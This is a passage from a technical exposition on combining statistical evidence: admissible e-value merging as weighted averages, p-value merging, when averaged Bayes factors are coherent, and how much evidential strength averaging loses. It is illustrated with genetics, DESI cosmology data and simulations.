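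A single e-value already shows the pattern. One might transform $E$ into $\sqrt{E}$, which is valid because the mean of a square root is at most the square root of the mean. But $(1+E)/2$ is also valid and never smaller. When $E$ is 9, for instance, it gives 5 instead of 3. Wang shows that any valid transformation $g$ lies below a straight line of this kind:

$$g(x)\le 1-h+hx\quad\text{for some } h \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

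All these lines pass through the point (1, 1). If none of them stayed above $g$, then one of them would lie below $g$ both at some $x_0<1$ and at some $y_0>1$. An e-variable that takes only the values $x_0$ and $y_0$, with probabilities that make its mean 1, would then give $g$ a mean above 1. In betting terms, the only useful way to use one e-value is to stake part of the dollar on it and keep the rest.

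For several e-values, Wang treats the choice of dependence as an optimal transport problem. The distribution of each e-variable is given, and the problem is to match up their values so that the expected output of $F$ is as large as possible. If $F$ is valid, even this largest expected output is at most 1.

Every transport problem of this kind has a dual, a second problem with the same answer. The dual looks for functions of one variable whose sum is never below $F$:

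$$F(x_1,\dots,x_K)\le\phi_1(x_1)+\dots+\phi_K(x_K).$$

For example, the geometric mean of two factors, $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$, never exceeds the sum of $x_1/2$ and $x_2/2$. The expected value of such a sum depends only on the factors' separate distributions, so it is an upper bound on the expected value of $F$ under every kind of dependence. By duality, the lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case expected value of $F$, and is therefore at most 1.

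The best functions might differ from one set of distributions to another. A minimax theorem, which allows a maximum and a minimum to change places, supplies a single set of functions that works, up to a small error $\varepsilon$, for all e-variables with values below some bound. Each $\phi_k$ then has its own limit $T_k$ on its expected value, and these limits add up to at most $1+\varepsilon$. By the result for a single e-value,

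$$\phi_k(x)\le T_k(1-h_k+h_kx).$$

Adding these $K$ lines gives each input a weight of $T_kh_k$ and the constant 1 the remaining weight. The theorem follows by letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero and the bound on the values go to infinity.

*A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions* (Clerico, 2025) proves the same theorem with much less machinery. Suppose an experiment produces one of several lists of numbers, and the probability-weighted average of the lists is $(1,\dots,1)$. Each position in the list is then an e-variable, so the average output of a valid $F$ over the lists is at most 1.

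Now picture $F$ as a surface above the space of inputs, and cover it with the lowest concave surface that never dips below it. The height of this cover at the point $(1,\dots,1)$ is the highest average output that any such experiment can approach, so it is also at most 1. A concave surface always has a flat plane that touches it at a given interior point and lies on or above it everywhere else. Hence

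$$F(u_1,\dots,u_K)\le 1+\sum_{k=1}^K w_k(u_k-1).$$

Because $F$ is never negative, the plane cannot fall below zero for nonnegative inputs. Therefore no $w_k$ is negative, and setting every input to zero shows that the $w_k$ add up to at most 1. The right-hand side is thus a weighted average of the inputs and the constant 1. Clerico's argument does not assume that the output rises with the inputs, so dropping that condition from the definition of a merging rule would not allow a better rule.

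### Eleven rules applied to the same five factors

The table applies some common rules to the factors 10, 5, 3, 2 and 0.5, in that order.

| Rule | Result | Valid under any dependence? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 150 | No | – |
| Largest factor | 10 | No | – |
| Root mean square | 5.3 | No | – |
| Median | 3 | No | – |
| First factor only | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Average | 4.1 | Yes | Yes |
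| Half the average plus one half | 2.55 | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 2.7 | Yes | No, the average dominates it |
| Largest factor divided by five | 2 | Yes | No, the average dominates it |
| Harmonic mean | 1.6 | Yes | No, the average dominates it |
| Smallest factor | 0.5 | Yes | No, the average dominates it |

The median is invalid even though it gives less than the average here. If three of the five factors, picked at random, equal 5/3 and the other two are zero, each factor has mean 1 but the median is always 5/3. Validity depends on how a rule behaves for all possible inputs, so a low result on one list doesn't show that the rule is valid.

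Dividing the largest factor by five corrects for choosing it after seeing the data. In the lottery example, this reduces the inflated 5 to 1. The average is better because it divides the sum of all five factors by five, not just the largest. For the same reason, it dominates twice the second-largest factor divided by five, three times the third-largest divided by five, and so on. Vovk and Wang point out that even the largest of these numbers is a valid result, but that there is no sense in using it.

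Multiplying the dominated rules by a constant does not fix them either. The geometric mean equals the average when all the factors are equal, and the largest factor divided by five equals the average when the other four are zero. So for both rules, any multiplier above 1 would push the result above the average for some inputs, which Proposition 3.1 rules out when the result exceeds 1.

Wang's theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. A weighted average of these five factors can be anything from 0.5 to 10, depending on the weights, so someone who chose the weights after seeing the factors could report almost any conclusion. Equal weights are the natural choice for someone with no prior reason to favour one source over another.

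### P-values are harder to merge

A p-value has to satisfy a different condition. For every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the probability under the null that it is at most $\alpha$ must be at most $\alpha$. The average of two p-values may not satisfy this condition. For example, if $U$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 under the null, then $U$ and $1-U$ are both p-values. Their average is not a p-value because it is always 1/2, and a p-value can be 1/2 or less at most half the time under the null.

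Doubling the average solves the problem, and this example shows that no smaller multiplier would do. Ramdas and Wang prove that 2 is enough by turning the p-values into e-values. For a chosen level $\alpha$, let

$$E_k=\frac{2}{\alpha}\Big(1-\frac{P_k}{\alpha}\Big)\ \text{ if } P_k\le\alpha,\quad\text{and } E_k=0\text{ otherwise.}$$

Each $E_k$ has mean at most 1 under the null. If twice the average p-value is at most $\alpha$, then the average of the $E_k$ is at least $1/\alpha$. By Markov's inequality, that happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

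The zero in the definition of $E_k$ also makes it possible to improve on the doubled average. For p-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.9, twice the average is 0.61, because the one large p-value outweighs the two small ones. However, the average of the three e-values is at least $1/\alpha$ for every $\alpha \ge 0.04$, so 0.04 is a valid combined p-value.

Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, showed that, among rules that scale with their inputs, every admissible rule for merging p-values also uses a weighted average of e-values. At each level $\alpha$, the rule converts the p-values to e-values, takes a weighted average and rejects the null if the average is at least $1/\alpha$. The conversion depends on $\alpha$, and many conversions are possible, so there is no single formula for merging p-values comparable to the average for e-values.

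The best-known rule, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of p-values. It gives 0.03 in the example above, which is better than 0.04. For three p-values of 0.04, though, it gives 0.12, while the doubled average gives 0.08. Vovk and colleagues also improved a rule that Hommel proposed in 1983. They found that the admissibility of their version can depend on whether the number of p-values is prime.

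Wang's theorem carries over to the simpler case of yes-or-no tests. Dividing a 5% test's outcome (1 for rejection, 0 otherwise) by 0.05 gives an e-variable that is either 20 or 0, and the only admissible way to merge such tests is a weighted average of their outcomes. If two of three tests reject the null, the equally weighted average is 2/3, which means rejecting the null with probability 2/3. A majority vote would reject it outright, but that is not a 5% test, because it could reject a true null 7.5% of the time if the rejections always came in pairs.

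Vovk and Wang observe that independence reverses the difficulty, making p-values easier to combine than e-values. The joint distribution of independent, uniformly distributed p-values is fully known, so any sensible score computed from them can be converted into a valid p-value. For independent e-values, only an upper limit on each mean is known, and the admissible rules are far more varied than weighted averages.

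## What does an averaged Bayes factor mean for someone updating a prior?

A weighted average of Bayes factors is a valid e-value under any dependence, but someone updating a prior needs the joint Bayes factor for all the evidence, which the average rarely equals. The average is the exact Bayes factor for a different alternative hypothesis, in which only one of the sources carries information. How useful it is for updating depends on how closely that alternative resembles the claim in question.

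### Separate factors do not determine the joint factor

Suppose two reports, like the two symptoms in the earlier example, each have a 50% chance of appearing if $H_1$ is true and a 10% chance if $H_0$ is true. Each has a Bayes factor of 5, so their average is also 5. If both appear, the joint factor depends on how often they appear together under each hypothesis, which the separate percentages don't determine. The last column of the table uses a 10% prior.

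| How the reports are related | Both appear under $H_1$ | Both appear under $H_0$ | Joint factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together under $H_1$, independent under $H_0$ | 50% | 1% | 50 | 85% |
| Independent under both | 25% | 1% | 25 | 74% |
| Always together under both | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |
| Independent under $H_1$, always together under $H_0$ | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 22% |
| Almost never together under $H_1$, independent under $H_0$ | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 | 1% |

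The two reports can appear together from 0% to 50% of the time under $H_1$, and from 0% to 10% under $H_0$. Since both ranges start at zero, the joint factor can be arbitrarily small or large. By the chain rule, the joint factor is the first report's factor of 5 times the second report's factor *given the first*, which could be anything.

The average is therefore not a lower bound on the joint factor. If $H_1$ is true in 1,000 of 10,000 cases that fit the last row, both reports appear in one of those 1,000 cases and in 90 of the other 9,000. $H_1$ is then true in about 1% of the cases with both reports, but someone who used the average as a Bayes factor would put its probability at 36% in each of them. The e-value guarantee still holds, since the average reaches 5 in 1% of the cases where $H_0$ is true, and the limit is 20%.

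Knowing the probabilities behind the factors sometimes narrows the range of possible joint factors. If each report has a 90% chance of appearing under $H_1$ and a 10% chance under $H_0$, both appear together at least 80% of the time under $H_1$ and at most 10% of the time under $H_0$, so the joint factor is at least 8. If the chances are 9% and 1%, each report still has a factor of 9, but the joint factor has no positive lower bound. Someone who sees only the factors can't tell these cases apart.

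### The alternative behind the average

Suppose the null is simple and gives probability $p(x)$ to all the evidence $x=(x_1,\dots,x_K)$. The evidence from source $k$ alone has probability $p_k(x_k)$ under the null and $q_k(x_k)$ under the alternative, so its Bayes factor is $E_k=q_k(x_k)/p_k(x_k)$.

Now imagine a world in which only source $k$ is informative. Its evidence follows $q_k$, and the rest of the evidence, $x_{-k}$, behaves as the null predicts given $x_k$. The probability of all the evidence in that world is $q_k(x_k)\,p(x_{-k}\mid x_k)$. Dividing by the probability under the null gives

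$$\frac{q_k(x_k)\,p(x_{-k}\mid x_k)}{p(x)}=\frac{q_k(x_k)\,p(x_{-k}\mid x_k)}{p_k(x_k)\,p(x_{-k}\mid x_k)}=\frac{q_k(x_k)}{p_k(x_k)}=E_k.$$

If the informative source is $k$ with probability $w_k$, the likelihood ratio for the resulting mixture is

$$\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,\frac{q_k(x_k)\,p(x_{-k}\mid x_k)}{p(x)}=\sum_{k=1}^K w_kE_k,$$

which is the weighted average. The weights are the probabilities that each source is the informative one. Any weight on the constant 1 is the probability that no source is informative, in which case the alternative makes the same predictions as the null.

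This also explains why one can compute the average without knowing how the sources depend on each other. The alternative takes its dependence from the null, so the term for that dependence, $p(x_{-k}\mid x_k)$, is the same in the numerator and the denominator and cancels. With a composite null, the same construction works for each distribution in the null, but the alternative changes with the distribution.

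Suppose the two reports in the example are independent under the null. If only one of them is informative, whichever it is, both appear with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. Dividing by the 1% probability under the null gives 5. If the reports always coincide under the null, both appear with probability 50% when one is informative and 10% under the null, so the ratio is again 5.

However, the mixture matches the original $H_1$ in only one of these two cases. When the reports are independent under the null, each has a 50% chance of appearing if it is the informative one and a 10% chance if it is not, so its overall chance under the mixture is 30%. A single report then has a Bayes factor of 3, not 5. A forecaster who believes that $H_1$ gives each report a 50% chance is therefore using a different alternative from the mixture. When the reports always coincide, the mixture gives each a 50% chance,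 and the average is the correct joint factor.

The correlated normal measurements from the earlier example fall between these extremes. If measurement $k$ is the informative one, its mean is $a$, and every other measurement has mean $ra$, where $r$ is the correlation. The others shift only because they are correlated with measurement $k$. If $r=1$, they all have mean $a$, as under the original alternative. As $r$ falls towards zero, the mixture becomes less like a hypothesis that shifts every mean.

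### When only one source is informative

Geneticists often have good reason to use this kind of mixture. In *Imputation-Based Analysis of Association Studies*, Servin and Stephens (2007) tested whether a region of DNA contains a variant that affects a measured trait. They computed a Bayes factor for each variant against the null that none has an effect. If at most one variant has an effect, and each is equally likely to be the one, the Bayes factor for the whole region is the mean of the single-variant Bayes factors.

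Neighbouring variants tend to be strongly correlated, but the mean needs no correction for that, because the factors are for alternative explanations of the same trait measurements. If five variants had factors of 10, 5, 3, 2 and 0.5, the region's factor would be 4.1. Assuming that one of the five has an effect, the probability that it is the first would be 10/20.5, or 49%. Servin and Stephens also tried a prior that gives equal weight to one, two, three or four causal variants. They found that a factor computed under the single-variant assumption could still detect an effect well when several variants were responsible.

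The same reasoning applies to several analyses of one dataset. If the teams share a simple null but choose different alternatives, the average of their Bayes factors is the Bayes factor for someone who considers those alternatives equally likely. Servin and Stephens were unsure how large genetic effects typically are, so they recommend trying several values and averaging the resulting Bayes factors.

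According to Wilson (2020), in *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests*, a mean Bayes factor is appropriate when mutually exclusive alternatives are compared with a common null on the same data. For independent datasets that bear on related hypotheses, Wilson recommends Fisher's method, which is based on the product of the p-values.

Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, had earlier applied model averaging to p-values in a study of neuroticism with 6.5 million variants and 170,911 people. No single variant on chromosome 12 met the usual threshold for significance, but some regions of 10 million base pairs did. This method resembles averaging e-values but lacks the same guarantee, because the reciprocal of a p-value can have an infinite mean under the null. For 1,000 tests with a target error rate of 1%, Wilson found that the worst dependence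 raised the error rate 6.2-fold.

Most lists of evidence instead contain different evidence for one hypothesis. Suppose an auditor has a Bayes factor for each of a company's five accounts. If the auditor suspects that a clerk stole from one account, and nobody knows which, averaging is the right way to combine the factors. If the auditor suspects that the whole company is failing, all five accounts should show signs of it, and the average will usually understate consistent evidence unless the accounts largely duplicate each other.

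Assuming that exactly one source is informative is also much stronger than assuming that any source might be uninformative. With the factors 10, 5, 3, 2 and 0.5, the first assumption gives a combined factor of 4.1. Suppose each source has its own 20% chance of being informative, and all the evidence is independent. Each factor $e$ then becomes $0.8+0.2e$, and the product is 7.6. On average one source is informative in both cases, but the second allows several to be informative at once.

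### Factors that point in opposite directions

Averaging treats the two hypotheses differently. If two pieces of evidence have Bayes factors of 10 and 0.1 against $H_0$, their average is 5.05 against $H_0$. Swapping the hypotheses turns the factors into 0.1 and 10, which average to 5.05 against $H_1$. If the original factors are likelihood ratios between simple hypotheses, both averages are valid e-values. Someone with a 10% prior on $H_1$ could use the first average to reach 36% or the second to reach 2%. A Bayesian who knew that the evidence was independent would multiply 10 by 0.1, get 1, and stay at 10%.

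To merge evidence against $H_1$ as strongly as the guarantee allows, one has to average the reciprocals. Turning the result back into a factor for $H_1$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{1}{e_k}}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^K 1/e_k},$$

the harmonic mean of the original factors, which is about 0.2 here. Against $H_0$, the ordinary average dominates the harmonic mean. For evidence against $H_1$ the positions reverse, and the ordinary average is needlessly weak.

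Neither choice exaggerates the evidence in the sense of the e-value guarantee. For likelihood ratios between simple hypotheses, any rule whose output always lies between the harmonic and the ordinary mean meets both requirements. The output never exceeds the ordinary mean, so its expected value is at most 1 under $H_0$. It also never falls below the harmonic mean, so the expected value of its reciprocal is at most 1 under $H_1$.

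The geometric mean always lies in this range, and it treats the hypotheses alike because swapping them turns the result into its reciprocal. For 10 and 0.1, it is 1. For the factors 10, 5, 3, 2 and 0.5, the harmonic, geometric and ordinary means are 1.6, 2.7 and 4.1, which raise a 10% prior to 15%, 23% and 31%. A forecaster who wants a single number and is equally concerned about both errors has a good reason to choose the geometric mean, even though it is weaker than the best valid rule in either direction.

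The joint factor can lie outside the range between the means. If two factors are both 5, all three means are 5, but the joint factor could be 50 or 0.1. Averaging only the factors above 1 is also invalid, because the weights would then depend on the data.

### Choosing an action instead of a number

A person who has to act could skip the merged factor and look for a decision rule that works well under any dependence, as de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) do in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*. They assume the decision-maker knows how each source behaves under each hypothesis but not how the sources behave together, and they look for the rule with the highest guaranteed average payoff.

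In their example, half of a group of patients have Covid and half have flu. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and costs a flu patient 20. Coughs occur in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and fevers in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases, but no study has looked at both symptoms together. Treating everyone who coughs is worth

$$\tfrac12\,(0.9\times30-0.5\times20)=8.5$$

per patient, whatever the dependence. Treating everyone without a fever is worth 6.5. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that no rule that combines the symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. With two hypotheses and two possible actions, relying on the best single source is always optimal in this sense.

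Using the average as a Bayes factor does worse by this standard. Treatment is worthwhile if the probability of Covid is above 40%, which requires a Bayes factor above 2/3 when the prior odds are even. The average factor for Covid is above 2/3 for all patients except those with a fever and no cough, so the policy is to treat everyone else. Multiplying the factors leads to the same decisions. If the symptoms are independent in both diseases, this policy has a value of 8.75, slightly more than the cough rule. But if, among patients without a fever, all those with Covid cough and none of those with flu do, the policy treats 90% of Covid patients and 60% of flu patients, and its value falls to 7.5.

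Relying on one source is a weighted average with all the weight on that source, but here the payoffs determine which source to choose. With more actions, using several sources can guarantee more than using one. If there is also a treatment for flu with the same benefit and cost, using coughs to decide on the first treatment and fever to decide on the second guarantees 17, while using one symptom for both guarantees 15.

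Averaging does share one attractive property with these robust rules, which is that it respects unanimity. De Oliveira and colleagues show that, with two hypotheses, a robust decision-maker can take any action that every source supports. Similarly, if every Bayes factor is above the threshold for acting, so is their average. Their product can still fall below it. With a threshold of 2/3, for example, two independent factors of 0.8 each favour acting, but their product of 0.64 does not.

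The payoff guarantee applies to a policy fixed before anyone sees the evidence, such as a treatment guideline. It averages over everything the sources might show, much as the e-value guarantee does. A forecaster with two particular reports in hand may instead want the worst case for those reports. In the opening example, that worst case is a joint factor of zero, which is useless unless one limits the possible dependence. De Oliveira and colleagues cite work by Levy and Razin that sets such limits.

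### The dispute over composability

Chugg and colleagues compare several measures of evidence on 21 criteria. One of these, "composability under dependence", requires that people can combine evidence from several sources without strong assumptions about how the sources are related. They say that e-values meet this criterion but likelihood ratios and Bayes factors do not.

A likelihood ratio against a simple null is an e-value, but merged e-values and merged Bayes factors must meet different standards. A merged e-value only has to be a valid e-value, and even the constant 1 would qualify. A merged Bayes factor has to be the joint Bayes factor for the hypothesis that the separate factors were about. Chugg and colleagues are right that nobody can calculate this joint factor from the separate factors alone, as the example of the two reports shows, but averaging them doesn't produce it either.

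A Bayesian can also object that averaging is not a coherent way to update. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and receives a report with a Bayes factor of 10, which raises the probability to 53%. A second report has a factor of 5, so the average is 7.5, and applying that to the original prior gives 45%. The second report favours $H_1$ on its own, yet it lowers the forecaster's probability. That would be correct only if the second report counted against $H_1$ given the first.

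The average is coherent for someone who held the mixture alternative from the start. If the reports are independent under the null, that person gives the first report a factor of only 5.5, the average of 10 (if the first source is the informative one) and 1 (if it is not). Their probability rises to 38% after the first report and to 45% after the second. Updating becomes incoherent when someone uses the full factor of 10 for the first report and later switches to the average.

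A Bayesian can instead assign probabilities to the possible kinds of dependence. In the opening example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the reports are independent under both hypotheses and a 10% chance that one is a copy of the other. Both reports then appear with probability 27.5% under $H_1$ and 1.9% under $H_0$, so the joint factor is about 14.5. It is this far below 25 because, when $H_0$ is true, copying accounts for more than half of the cases in which both reports appear.

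This answer depends on the probability of copying, and someone who put it at 50% would get 6.8. Ramdas and Wang complain that Bayesian analyses often convince the scientist who carries them out but nobody else, and disagreement about dependence gives others another reason to remain unconvinced. The average doesn't require anyone to agree on the probability of copying.

The Bayesian has the better argument when the goal is to update one's own odds, because even a rough estimate of the chance of copying uses knowledge that averaging discards. The average is more useful for a claim that has to convince people who disagree about the overlap. The factor of 14.5 lacks an e-value's guarantee if the reports are copies. In that case it appears 10% of the time when $H_0$ is true, while an e-value can be that large at most 7% of the time.

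## How much evidential strength does averaging give up?

Averaging can give up anywhere from none to nearly all of the evidential strength. If the pieces of evidence are copies of each other, the average is the correct joint factor. If they are independent and all favor the same hypothesis, the average is little stronger than one piece alone.

The evidential strength of a factor is its natural logarithm, so multiplying factors adds their strengths. A factor of 1 has strength 0, a factor of 10 has strength 2.3 and a factor of 100 has strength 4.6. A loss of 2.3 means the reported factor is ten times too small.

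### The loss compared with multiplying

When $K$ factors all equal $e$, the product has strength $K\log e$ and the average has strength $\log e$. When $e > 1$, averaging therefore loses $(K-1)\log e$, which grows with each added factor.

The loss is much smaller when one strong factor $E$ stands among $K-1$ uninformative factors of 1. The product is then $E$ and the average is $(E+K-1)/K$, so the loss is

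$$\log E-\log\frac{E+K-1}{K}=\log K-\log\!\Big(1+\frac{K-1}{E}\Big)\le\log K.$$

| Factors | Product | Strength | Average | Strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 2 | 1,024 | 6.93 | 2 | 0.69 | 6.24 |
| Five of 3 | 243 | 5.49 | 3 | 1.10 | 4.39 |
| 10, 5, 3, 2 and 0.5 | 150 | 5.01 | 4.1 | 1.41 | 3.60 |
| One of 100, nine of 1 | 100 | 4.61 | 10.9 | 2.39 | 2.22 |
| One of 100, nine of 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.63 | 10.45 | 2.35 | −3.98 |

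From a prior of 10%, the ten factors of 2 give a posterior probability of 99% if multiplied and 18% if averaged. The factor of 100 with nine factors of 1 gives 92% if multiplied and 55% if averaged. In the last row, averaging gives the higher posterior probability, because the nine mildly unfavourable factors cancel the strong one in the product but hardly affect the average.

The limit of $\log K$ holds more generally when the average is compared with the strongest factor instead of the product, because the average is always at least the largest factor divided by $K$. With unequal weights, the average loses at most $\log(1/w)$ relative to a factor with weight $w$. These losses grow slowly, and even with 100 equally weighted sources the loss is at most $\log 100 \approx 4.6$.

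The average also cannot exceed the largest factor, so many modest arguments together never count for more than the strongest one. Any number of factors of 19 average to 19, which is less than a single factor of 20. This is a serious defect for a circumstantial case, in which no single item proves much and the strength comes from the number of items.

### The loss compared with the correct answer

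If the evidence overlaps, the product is too large, so comparing the average with it overstates how much strength averaging gives up. The right benchmark is the joint likelihood ratio, which accounts for the overlap.

Suppose there are ten measurements. Each is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0 under the null and $m=1.5$ under the alternative. Every pair has correlation $r=0.5$ under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio for one measurement $X$ is $\exp(mX-m^2/2)$, so its expected strength when the alternative is true is

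$$m\cdot m-\frac{m^2}{2}=\frac{m^2}{2}=1.125,$$

which corresponds to a factor of about 3.1. Multiplying the ten likelihood ratios gives an expected strength of 11.25, or a factor of about 77,000.

For equally correlated normal measurements, the joint likelihood ratio is the product raised to the power $1/(1+(K-1)r)$, as in the earlier example with five measurements. Its expected strength is therefore

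$$\frac{m^2}{2}\cdot\frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}=1.125\times\frac{10}{5.5}\approx2.05,$$

or a factor of about 7.7. The ten measurements are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and at this correlation no number of measurements is worth more than two. The product's factor is about 10,000 times too large. Under the null, the product reaches 1,000 about 5% of the time, when the limit for an e-value is 0.1%.

The expected strength of the average has no simple formula, but two inequalities confine it to a narrow range. The lower bound comes from the fact that an average is at least as large as the geometric mean. In logarithms,

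$$\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KE_k\Big)\ge\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\log E_k.$$

Under the alternative, the average has an expected strength of at least 1.125, the expected strength of a single measurement. Its expected strength is at most 2.05, because no e-variable has a greater expected strength than the joint likelihood ratio.

### Why nothing beats the joint likelihood ratio

This second fact is called log-optimality. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Nonparametric e-tests of symmetry*, give a short proof. Let $p$ and $q$ be the joint densities of all the evidence under the null $P$ and the alternative $Q$. For any e-variable $E$,

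$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log E]-\mathbb{E}_Q\!\Big[\log\frac qp\Big]=\mathbb{E}_Q\!\Big[\log\frac{E\,p}{q}\Big]\le\mathbb{E}_Q\!\Big[\frac{E\,p}{q}\Big]-1\le\mathbb{E}_P[E]-1\le0.$$

The first inequality uses $\log x\le x-1$. In the next step $q$ cancels, which turns an expectation under the alternative into one under the null, where an e-variable has expected value at most 1. The average of the ten likelihood ratios is an e-variable whatever their correlation, so the result applies to it.

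The expected logarithm is only one possible criterion. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) traces it to Kelly and Breiman, who studied optimal gambling. If a gambler reinvests everything, the bet with the highest expected logarithm makes the capital grow fastest in the long run, by the law of large numbers. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) interprets the criterion as a utility under which going from 10 to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

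Someone who cares only about crossing a fixed threshold might prefer a different e-variable. Ramdas and Wang warn that log-optimal e-values can have disappointingly low power, the probability of rejecting a false null. Vovk and Wang also call it crude to replace the whole distribution of the strength with its expected value. In the example, the strength of the correct joint factor has a standard deviation of about 2.0, almost as large as its mean. Even when the alternative is true, the joint factor is below 1, and so favours the null, about 16% of the time.

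### From independence to exact copies

In this example, the average has an expected strength of about 1.60, calculated by numerical integration. This corresponds to a factor of 5.0, compared with the correct factor of 7.7. The comparison changes greatly with the correlation. The table shows the expected strength under the alternative for the same ten measurements, with the corresponding factor in brackets.

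| Correlation | Correct joint factor | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 (77,000) | 11.25 (77,000) | 2.02 (7.6) |
| 0.2 | 4.02 (56) | 11.25 (77,000) | 1.86 (6.4) |
| 0.5 | 2.05 (7.7) | 11.25 (77,000) | 1.60 (5.0) |
| 1 | 1.125 (3.1) | 11.25 (77,000) | 1.125 (3.1) |

With zero correlation, the product is exactly right, and the average loses more than four fifths of the evidential strength. The average is then about 10,000 times too small. At a correlation of 0.5, the product is too large by about the same factor.

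Collecting more measurements would not rescue the average. Under the alternative, each likelihood ratio has expected value $e^{m^2}$, and so does their average. Because the expected logarithm of a quantity is at most the logarithm of its expected value,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KE_k\Big)\Big]\le m^2=2.25.$$

That is only twice the strength of one measurement, regardless of the number of measurements or their dependence. The correct strength for independent measurements is $1.125K$, which grows without limit as $K$ increases.

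In this example, the average becomes closer than the product to the correct strength once the correlation exceeds about 0.08. That threshold depends on the number and strength of the measurements, and someone combining two or three pieces of evidence could tolerate more correlation before preferring the average. The product overstates the evidence when correlations are positive, while the average, at least in this example, understates it.

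### Two releases of the same survey

In one real case from cosmology, the overlap is large but outsiders cannot measure it. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to trace the expansion of the universe. Its second data release contains the observations from the first, reprocessed together with new ones, and the DESI collaboration has not published how the errors in the two releases are correlated. In *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal*, Kim, Mota and Tamosiunas (2026) tested the standard hypothesis that dark energy is a cosmological constant and computed an e-value of 1.05 from the first release and 33.97 from the second.

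Their equally weighted average is 17.51, just below the threshold of 20 for a 5% test. Averaging loses 0.66 in strength compared with the second release alone, close to the maximum loss of $\log 2\approx0.69$ for two sources. Kim and colleagues also chose weights for future use that reserve five ninths of the total weight for the third release. Until that release appears, the weighted sum is 11.44.

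How much the average loses against the correct joint factor depends on the assumed overlap:

| Assumption about the two releases | Joint factor |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1,025 |
| The same fraction of the first release's noise persists everywhere | At least 64.7 |
| The correlations DESI uses in its own consistency check | 28.9 to 33.7 |
| The persisting fraction may differ between distance ranges | As low as 16.2 |
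| Any correlations consistent with the published errors | Anything above zero |

With DESI's own correlations, the average loses between 0.5 and 0.7, which is a factor of less than two. In the worst case of the fourth row, it loses nothing, since 17.51 is larger than 16.2.

The first row also shows that multiplying the separate e-values would be wrong even if the releases were independent. Their product is about 36. The joint factor is far higher because the separate e-values each start from the same broad prior, as with the two laboratories that split eight coin tosses.

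### Simulations with independent evidence

In *E-values*, Vovk and Wang simulated a case where averaging does about as badly as it can. They drew independent measurements with standard deviation 1 and a true mean of −0.1, and tested the null that the mean is 0. The e-value for each measurement was its likelihood ratio for a mean of −0.1 against a mean of 0. By the formula above, each measurement has an expected strength of only $0.1^2/2=0.005$, so strong evidence requires many measurements.

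One plot covers 10,000 measurements and shows medians over 100 runs. It mainly compares the product of the e-values with Fisher's method for combining p-values. The product is below the reciprocal of Fisher's p-value for roughly the first 2,000 measurements and then catches up.

That comparison favours Fisher's method, because the reciprocal of a p-value is not an e-value. The plot therefore also includes the Vovk–Sellke bound, an optimistic upper limit on the e-value that a standard family of conversions can produce from a p-value. The product's curve is above this bound.

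A second plot shows three rules that are much less efficient here: averaging the e-values, the Bonferroni correction, and Simes's method, which relaxes Bonferroni by using all the ranked p-values instead of only the smallest. Over the first 1,000 measurements, none of their medians across 1,000 runs comes close to a p-value of 5% or an e-value of 3.16, where "substantial" evidence begins on Jeffreys's scale.

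The set-up determines what the product and the average should be:

| Measurements | Median product | Typical average |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 148 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | $5\times10^{21}$ | 1.01 |

The average converges to $e^{0.01}$, about 1.01, which is the expected value of each likelihood ratio under the alternative. More measurements make the average more stable but do not increase its expected value.

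Averaging over possible alternatives gives up far less evidential strength than averaging over pieces of evidence. Vovk and Wang also tested a statistic that does not assume the true mean is known. It computes the product of the e-values for every possible mean, then averages these products using a standard normal prior. After 10,000 measurements, it loses about 4.6 out of 50 in strength, and its curve has caught up with that of Fisher's method. Averaging the 10,000 separate e-values would lose almost all of the 50.

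The product is much less reliable when only some of the evidence is informative. In another simulation, the first 5,000 measurements had a mean of −0.1 and the last 5,000 had a mean of 0. The product rose steeply over the first half, then fell back to about 1 over the second. The uninformative measurements shrank the product, as the uninformative streams did in the earlier ten-stream simulation. Averaging would not have helped, since the average would also have been about 1. Replacing each e-value $E$ with $(1+E)/2$ before multiplying helped, and the result was about equal to the reciprocal of Fisher's p-value.

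### When averaging wins

Averaging does best when a few results are strong and many are uninformative. Vovk and Wang tested 20 hypotheses with one measurement each. The mean was 0 for the ten true nulls and −4 for the ten false ones. To protect against false discoveries across the whole set, their procedure replaces each e-value with the lowest average of any group of e-values that includes it.

For the false nulls, this left adjusted e-values of about 100. A typical e-value was about 1,500 for a false null and 0.5 for a true one. Averaging one e-value of 1,500 with ten of 0.5 divides it by about 11, a loss of 2.4 in strength on the natural-log scale. The corresponding procedure for products multiplies it by 0.5 ten times, which leaves about 1.5. With 200 hypotheses, half of them false, averaging still gave about 10, while the product performed so poorly that Vovk and Wang left it off the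 plot.

Dubey and Huo found a similar reversal in a simulated cancer trial with ten independent groups of patients. The response rate was 5% in groups where the drug did nothing and 25% where it worked, and each round added one patient to every group. They averaged the number of rounds before the combined evidence crossed a threshold set for a 5% error rate, counting runs that had not crossed after 31 rounds as taking 32.

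| Groups in which the drug works | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 rounds | 18.3 rounds |
| 5 | 7.7 rounds | 6.6 rounds |
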